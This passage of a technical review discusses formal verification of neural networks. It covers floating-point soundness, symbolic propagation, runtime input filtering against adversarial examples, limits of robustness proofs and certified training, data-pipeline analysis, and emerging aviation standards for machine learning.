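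Rounding also invalidates the algebra that abstract domains rely on, such as regrouping a sum or cancelling a variable. Miné, in *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* (2004), solved this by replacing each rounded operation with a linear expression over the real numbers, whose coefficients are intervals wide enough to include the rounded result. If l₁ and l₂ are the expressions for two operands, the expression for their rounded sum is

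l₁ + l₂ + ε(l₁) + ε(l₂) + m·[−1, 1]

Here ε(l) is the relative error. In single precision, it multiplies the size of each coefficient in l by [−2⁻²³, 2⁻²³]. The last term covers results too close to zero for the usual precision, and m is the smallest positive number in the format, 2⁻¹⁴⁹. For two variables x and y, the rounded sum x ⊕ y satisfies

x ⊕ y ∈ [1 − 2⁻²³, 1 + 2⁻²³]·x + [1 − 2⁻²³, 1 + 2⁻²³]·y + [−2⁻¹⁴⁹, 2⁻¹⁴⁹]

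These intervals cover all four rounding modes of the floating-point standard. For (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴, the method gives a range slightly wider than [−5, 7]. The range is loose because the errors are proportional to the large intermediate numbers, but it includes both the machine's answer of 0 and the correct answer of 1. The analyser's own calculations also involve rounding, so it always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

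Once the errors are inside the intervals, ordinary algebra is valid again. If a program computes x − 0.25·x in single precision, the analyser can simplify this to about 0.75·x plus a tiny error. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* presents this replacement as a separate step before the choice of an abstract domain. A method designed alongside octagons could therefore also work with zonotopes and DeepPoly's linear bounds. Urban and Miné report that DeepZ and DeepPoly use it to make their treatment of each layer sound for floating-point arithmetic.

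Complete methods are typically sound only for real numbers. In *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out that Reluplex and two other verifiers, Planet and Sherlock, rely on linear programming solvers that use floating-point arithmetic. Such a solver may wrongly report that a set of constraints has no solution. Since a verifier looks for a counterexample by solving constraints, this mistake produces a false proof. According to Yang and colleagues, Sherlock's developers found several wrong results from Reluplex and blamed them on rounding.

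Yang and colleagues' results include a contradiction that the paper does not discuss. They ran Reluplex on 25 robustness questions about an ACAS Xu network, first alone and then with tighter starting bounds, which should affect only its speed. On one question, Reluplex alone found an adversarial example after 1,236 seconds, but with the tighter bounds it reported after 442 seconds that none existed. The cause could be rounding, a bug or a misprint.

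An attacker can also look for such failures deliberately. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents an efficient search for inputs that refute a complete verifier's robustness claims about a trained network. It also constructs networks, choosing both the architecture and the weights, for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. Incompleteness alone therefore does not protect a verifier from rounding errors. Jia and Rinard conclude that a reliable verifier must model the rounding in the network and in its own calculations, exactly or conservatively.

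### Symbolic propagation

Miné's *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains* (2006) introduces two ways of simplifying expressions before an analyser evaluates them. Astrée uses both. The first, linearisation, extends the 2004 method to expressions in general. The second records the formula that the program assigned to each variable and substitutes it for the variable in later expressions.

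A short program that computes an absolute value shows the benefit of substitution. Let x lie in [−10, 20]. The program sets y = x and then, if y ≤ 0, sets y = −x. In that branch, an interval analyser restricts y to at most 0 but still allows x to be as large as 20, so it computes that the new y may be −20. If the analyser records that y = x, it can apply the test to x as well. Then x lies in [−10, 0] in the branch, and the final range of y is [0, 20], which is exact.

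Yang and colleagues apply a similar idea to neural networks. Their analyser stores a linear formula for each neuron and treats each ReLU in one of three ways:

- If the ReLU is certainly on, the output keeps the formula of the input.
- If it is certainly off, the output is 0.
- If it is undecided, the output becomes a new symbol with its own numeric bounds.

In one of their examples, the inputs are x in [4, 6] and y in [3, 4]. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x − y, which are never negative, and the output is the first minus the second. Intervals alone give [14, 24]. Substituting the formulas gives x + 4y, which lies in [16, 22].

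Symbolic propagation made a large difference when few ReLUs were undecided. On one MNIST image and a network with 1,800 hidden neurons, plain intervals fixed 469 ReLUs as on or off, zonotopes fixed 770, and intervals with symbolic propagation fixed 1,773. However, the allowed change was small, because only pixels within 0.1 of full brightness could vary, and they could only get brighter. The bounds also cut Reluplex's total time on the 25 ACAS Xu questions from 9.2 hours to 1.4.

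The two methods are alike in detail. When two branches of a program meet, Miné's analyser keeps a variable's formula only if both branches agree on it, and Yang and colleagues use the same rule. An undecided ReLU joins two branches with different formulas, so it needs a new symbol. But Yang and colleagues present their work as an extension of the symbolic intervals in ReluVal, and the only work by Miné that they cite is a 2017 tutorial. They may have known his earlier methods, since two of them, Jiangchao Liu and Liqian Chen, wrote a paper with him the following year, but their paper doesn't establish that they drew on those methods.

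### Rejecting inputs while the network runs

That joint paper, *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), instead uses verification to screen inputs after a network is deployed. Developers usually measure robustness on a fixed set of test images before deployment, which tells them little about a new image. Liu and colleagues propose measuring the robustness radius of each new input and rejecting the input if the radius is too small. The radius depends only on where the network's answer changes, so a verifier can compute it without the image's correct label. Liu and colleagues expected misclassified inputs to have smaller radii than correctly classified ones. This is plausible for attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, because the altered image then lies just across the boundary between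 two classes.

They first tested the idea on a small network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons. A complete verifier took 11 seconds on average to check a single distance. Finding the radius by repeatedly halving the range of possible values takes eight or nine checks, or about a minute and a half per image. With the incomplete DeepZ domain, each check took less than a second. Some of the radii it proved were zero, and the rest were 44% to 100% of the exact radii.

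The main results come from a convolutional network that classified 98.62% of MNIST test images correctly. Liu and colleagues used three attacks. FGSM is a fast method that changes the pixels in one step of a chosen size, C&W uses full knowledge of the network to search for a very small change, and HopSkipJump works without access to the network's internals. They took 100 images of each kind and rejected every image for which DeepZ could not prove a radius of 0.01:

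| Kind of input | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 3% |
| Misclassified, no attack | 75% |
| FGSM, step size 0.1 | 95% |
| FGSM, step size 0.05 | 100% |
| C&W | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% |

A second, random sample gave similar figures. If these rates held for 10,000 ordinary images, the filter would reject about 104 of the 138 misclassified ones and 296 of the 9,862 correctly classified ones. The error rate among accepted images would fall from 1.4% to about 0.4%, but the filter would reject nearly three correctly classified images for every error it caught.

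The results on CIFAR-10 were worse. Liu and colleagues state that correctly classified inputs have much larger average radii than misclassified ones on all the networks they trained, but their figures contradict this. On three CIFAR-10 networks, FGSM examples with a step size of 0.1 had average radii of 0.0017, 0.0029 and 0.0009, compared with 0.0017, 0.0025 and 0.0008 for correctly classified images. With the smaller step, the FGSM averages were only slightly below those of correctly classified images. Each average covers ten images, so the exact order means little, but there is no sign of a large gap. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the networks' low accuracy of 65% to 74%. They did not test a more accurate CIFAR-10 network because such networks usually contain layers that verifiers at the time could not handle.

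The filter is therefore statistical, even though each check is a proof. When DeepZ proves a radius of 0.01, the network's answer is constant within that distance if the tool is sound, but it may still be wrong. The inference that an answer with a large radius is probably correct rests on the images and attacks in the experiments, and an attacker who knows about the filter can choose different ones.

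Liu and colleagues acknowledge this threat but believe that adversarial examples with large radii are hard to find on an accurate network. They did not run an attack that searches for such examples, and their FGSM results give some reason for doubt. On the MNIST convolutional network, increasing the step size from 0.05 to 0.1 raised the average radius of the adversarial examples from 0.0032 to 0.0055. An attacker who can make a more visible change may be able to push the input further past the boundary and obtain a larger radius.

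Their second reply is that the radii of correctly classified inputs often follow a normal distribution, so an attacker would have to imitate the whole distribution as well as exceed the threshold. The radii passed a test for normality in 25 of the 34 networks they trained. More importantly, their algorithm does not enforce this requirement. It accepts an input if either its radius is above a threshold or adding it to a window of recent inputs does not disturb the distribution much. An adversarial example with a large enough radius therefore passes regardless of the distribution. The second condition can only let more inputs through, and when Liu and colleagues mixed valid and adversarial inputs in random order, it admitted adversarial examples that the threshold alone would have rejected.

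## What a robustness proof leaves open

A verifier can prove that a network's answer stays the same near one chosen image. Urban and Miné argue that safety-critical use requires much more, and that engineers would have to verify the whole machine learning pipeline, from the preparation of the data to the deployed model. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Critical software must keep its failure rate acceptable under any circumstances.
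2. A trained model offers only probabilistic guarantees, which depend on its training data.
3. Most existing proofs concern the finished model, near chosen inputs, with nearness measured as a distance.
4. Mistakes also enter while people prepare the data and train the model.
5. Safe use therefore requires verification of the entire pipeline.

Three years later, Urban went through the same weaknesses phase by phase in the lecture slides *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024).

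### A failure rate that depends on the data

Any failure rate is a probability, so a probabilistic guarantee can be acceptable, but a model's measured error rate holds only for inputs like those in the test. Suppose a runway detector is wrong on 0.5% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones. On a test set with 5% fog, its error rate is about 1.5%. At an airport where half the images are foggy, it is wrong about 10% of the time.

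Testing is slow even when conditions stay the same. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million cases, a tester needs about three million independent cases without a failure. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, but only within a stated region, so its value depends on how well that region matches the inputs the system will receive in use.

### From single images to the whole input space

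A local robustness proof covers a box around one input. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1 and an allowed change of 0.1, the box fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the input space, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, and ten thousand such boxes fill at most about 10⁻⁵⁴⁴. These fractions exaggerate the problem, because most of the remaining space is noise that no camera would produce. Still, a new real image will almost certainly differ from every test image by more than 0.1 in some pixel, so none of the proofs covers it. The input filter that Miné co-developed avoids this by checking each new image as it arrives.

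Urban and Miné would prefer proofs of global robustness. Any useful classifier changes its answer somewhere, and inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close, so global robustness cannot require local robustness at every point. In 2017, Cheng and colleagues therefore considered only inputs that the network assigns to a class with high enough confidence, and asked how far such an input must move before that class drops out of the network's top few choices. Their method handled networks with at most 60 inputs and 70 hidden neurons, and sometimes needed a high confidence threshold to finish.

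Libra, a tool that Urban built with Maria Christakis and two other colleagues, instead restricts which inputs may change. The user chooses a sensitive input, such as a loan applicant's age, and Libra looks for cases in which the answer depends on it. The property to prove is

C(x) = C(x′) for all x and x′ that differ only in the sensitive input

Libra divides the input space into boxes until each has few enough undecided ReLUs, and groups the boxes with the same on/off pattern. For each group, it uses polyhedra to work backwards from every possible answer to the inputs that lead to it. It then drops all constraints on the sensitive input. If the regions for two different answers now overlap, the network is biased in the overlap.

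A model might refuse a loan when amount + 0.2 × age > 0.8, with both inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Age adds at most 0.2 to the sum, so it can change the decision only when the amount is above 0.6 and at most 0.8. For all other amounts, the model is provably fair in the sense that the decision doesn't depend on age. A model that refuses everyone would also be fair in this sense, so proving fairness doesn't establish that the decisions are good.

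Urban and Miné report that Libra might need a few days to cover the full input space of a network with 20 hidden neurons. It took about three hours on a network with 1,280, but covered only a fraction of the input space. The running time depends more on the size of the region than on the size of the network, so the three-hour result doesn't show that global proofs are practical for large networks. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced Libra, also states that the guarantees hold only for boxes that the analysis can handle within the user's limits, but it notes that an earlier method with definite guarantees, for other fairness criteria, had only handled networks with up to two hidden neurons.

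In a 2025 habilitation, a French qualification for senior researchers, Urban still describes Libra as limited to inputs with few dimensions and networks with hundreds of hidden neurons. Some aircraft functions are small enough to fit these limits. Libra was designed to verify fairness, but in a project with Airbus, Urban used it to verify a safety property of a network that estimates braking distance. Urban proved that altitude, within its expected range, does not alter the predicted risk of overrunning the runway.

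### Changes that a distance does not capture

Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing. If a camera tilts by one degree, pixels along the edge of a sign may switch from black to white, the largest possible change, although the sign is the same. Conversely, a faraway pedestrian in fog may differ from the background by less than ε. A proof that the network outputs "road clear" for every image within ε of the empty road is then also a proof that it will miss this pedestrian.

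Some verifiers allow other kinds of change. Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on rotations between −45 and 65 degrees. Calzavara and colleagues, working on decision trees, let the user write the allowed changes as a small program. Urban and Miné asked for more such properties, specific to each application. Progress since then has been uneven. CEA-List, the institute that develops PyRAT, describes the usual benchmarks in *Verification of neural networks* as biased towards one class of problems and far removed from the needs of industrial users.

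Urban came to a similar view while working with Fujitsu, where the team found that proving a prediction stable was not enough for people to trust it in practice. They therefore began to verify whether the explanation of the prediction was stable too. An explanation can be a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the answer. In an example from Urban's slides, a small network's output weights four pixels by 4, 6, 5 and 5. Darkening the image turns off one ReLU, and the weights become 1, 5, 3 and 4. A network may keep its answer while basing it on different parts of the image.

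Urban and Miné also want proofs to cover unexpected inputs, because a malfunctioning sensor may supply one. Ordinary code can reject values outside the verified range before they reach the network, and an analyser such as Astrée can check that code. But if a sensor is stuck at a plausible value, the code will accept it. The network may then behave as proved and still give the wrong advice, because the proof relates its answer to the sensor reading, not to the real situation.

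### Robust training and its cost

Developers can also try to make a network robust during training. Let L(θ, x′, y) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong a network with weights θ is on the input x′ when the correct answer is y. Robust training looks for weights that make the worst case near each training input x as small as possible:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x′, y), where ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

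Computing the maximum exactly is usually too slow, so training methods estimate it. Adversarial training uses the highest loss that an attack program finds. Certified training uses an upper bound that a verifier proves. The true value lies between them:

loss found by the attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ proven bound

The two-input network has a true maximum output of 2. An attack that tries only x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 finds an output of 1, while interval analysis gives an upper bound of 4. Training the network to lower its output at the attacked point may leave the true maximum unchanged. Training can instead lower the interval bound, which must also lower the true maximum if the bound falls far enough. But this penalises the network for the imprecision of the intervals as well as for real errors, so the network may have to lose some accuracy to become easier to analyse.

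Urban and Miné describe models produced by certified training as significantly less accurate than those produced by adversarial training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contains a theorem showing that any robust model must lose some accuracy on certain data, in which many features are each only weakly related to the correct answer.

For example, let the label be +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 90% of the time. Each of 100 weak features is 0.3 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features has the correct sign 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 can give it the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot change the strong feature's sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature is robust but right only 90% of the time.

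The verifier's imprecision is a separate problem, and it can be solved in principle. Baader and colleagues proved that any continuous function can be closely approximated by a ReLU network for which interval analysis is almost exact. However, training will not necessarily find such a network.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) presents AD-CERT, a certified training method in which one network learns with the help of another. The paper reports standard accuracy on unchanged images, the share of images still classified correctly under a strong attack, and the share that a verifier proves robust. The true robust accuracy lies between the last two. The experiments use seven-layer networks, and on CIFAR-10 each colour value may change by at most 2/255 or 8/255 of its range.

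Published results for different methods are hard to compare. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) retrained networks with the best published settings in a single codebase, to rule out differences in code as the cause of its improvements. Some of the original papers had not reported results for the type of verifier used in the comparison.

Certified training guarantees robustness at most around the training inputs, so it gives no guarantee for a new image. In 2021 Urban and Miné called for methods that track how a model's behaviour evolves during training, or that constrain training to enforce a chosen property. Urban's later projects on training have more practical aims. One adapts certified training to improve resistance to actual attacks, and another uses abstract interpretation while training decision trees to produce smaller trees.

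### Silent mistakes in data preparation

Urban and Miné call the software that gathers and cleans data the most fragile part of the pipeline. People often write it for a single use and test it poorly, and it relies on unstated assumptions about the data. Suppose a script is meant to combine braking tests from dry, wet and icy runways, but a typing error makes it load the wet file twice. The script doesn't crash, and it produces a normal-looking table. If the developers take their test data from the same table, the trained model may score well, because the test data contains no icy runways either.

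Urban and Miné cite a real case from a 2014 critique by Herndon, Ash and Pollin of a well-known economics paper on public debt and growth. The original paper's spreadsheet left five countries out of an average, and the result looked plausible.

Urban and Peter Müller published an analysis in 2018 that detects input data a program never uses. Under their definition, an ordinary deterministic script uses an input if changing that input alone can change the outcome. The definition also covers programs that behave randomly or never stop. The analyser works backwards from the outcome. In the runway example, the final table depends on the dry and wet files but not the icy one, so the analyser reports the icy file as unused. A person still has to decide whether the omission was a mistake.

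The analysis of unused data would not report that the script loaded the wet file twice. Urban and Miné therefore also asked for methods that detect duplicated data and track where data came from. Urban and researchers at Microsoft have since extended the original framework to data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the training data. For example, a script may divide every value by the largest value in the whole table before setting some rows aside for testing. If the largest value is in a test row, it has influenced every training row, and the test score may be too high. The new analysis can prove that the training and test data are independent. The model's probabilistic guarantee depends on this independence because developers estimate its error rate from the test data.

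### When a model's history matters

An engineer who verifies ordinary software could object that a proof about the deployed model makes its history irrelevant. Astrée analyses a program the same way whoever wrote it, and a network that meets its specification does so whatever data it learned from. This objection is not in the review, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies similar reasoning to AI-based tools that aviation companies use. EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs.

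The objection is convincing when a network has a complete reference to match. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, were designed to replace a lookup table. If a verifier proved that their scores stay close enough to the table's for every input, nobody would need to examine the training process to trust the replacement. Urban and Miné themselves ask for methods that find the largest difference between a model and its reference.

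Image recognition has no such reference, because nobody can define which arrays of pixels show a runway. The labelled images take its place. If some labels are wrong, the network may learn the wrong answer, and a robustness proof will only show that this answer is stable. EASA likewise states that the behaviour of a machine learning model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

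A robustness proof does not rule out a backdoor. *From Approximation to Emergence* counts poisoned data and backdoors, which attackers plant during training, among the threats to robustness. Suppose an attacker adds training images of stop signs with a yellow sticker, labelled as speed limits. The network may misread every stop sign with that sticker and still be provably robust around every clean image. The proof covers only changes of up to ε per pixel, and the sticker changes some pixels by far more.

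The reply supports a narrower conclusion than Urban and Miné's. A proof about the deployed model can be enough if there is a full specification. Without one, evidence about the data and training is necessary, and verifying the pipeline's code does not provide all of it. For example, an analyser can prove that a script used every file it was given, but not that the files contain enough photographs of foggy runways.

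### Language models

Large language models are hard to verify for several reasons. They have billions of parameters, far more than the small transformers in the 2025 verification competition. Distance between inputs is also less useful for text than for images. "Delete the file" and "Do not delete the file" differ by two words but call for opposite actions, while two requests with the same meaning may have no words in common. There is also no complete specification of a good answer.

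Proofs are easier to apply to some of a language model's outputs. If the model writes a C program, Astrée can check it for run-time errors like any other C program. Any resulting proof holds regardless of how the model was trained, but it covers only that program.

In the 2021 review, safety means the reliability of software in aircraft, cars and other critical systems. The review's technical recommendations do not show what Miné thinks about AI alignment, AI regulation or the wider risks of AI.

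### Standards for machine learning in aircraft

European aviation rules are moving towards Urban and Miné's view that assurance should cover the whole pipeline, but not towards requiring formal proof at each stage. EASA suggests that authorities ask developers how they selected, labelled and protected their data, and how they verified the model's performance and robustness. It wants more evidence where the safety risk is higher.

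Formal methods can supply part of that evidence. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concludes that formal methods can be used to assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for some certification objectives, but it doesn't recommend a particular tool. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives for a model's data and operating conditions.

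EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist or cooperate with people. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released draft guidance that adds coverage of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and advanced automation, which may run with little or no human intervention.

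The aviation industry is writing its own standard through two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE. Their joint committee has worked on AI since 2019. Its main document, called ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE, will give guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE has since moved the target to 31 December 2026 and plans to publish supporting information and a separate report on reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027.
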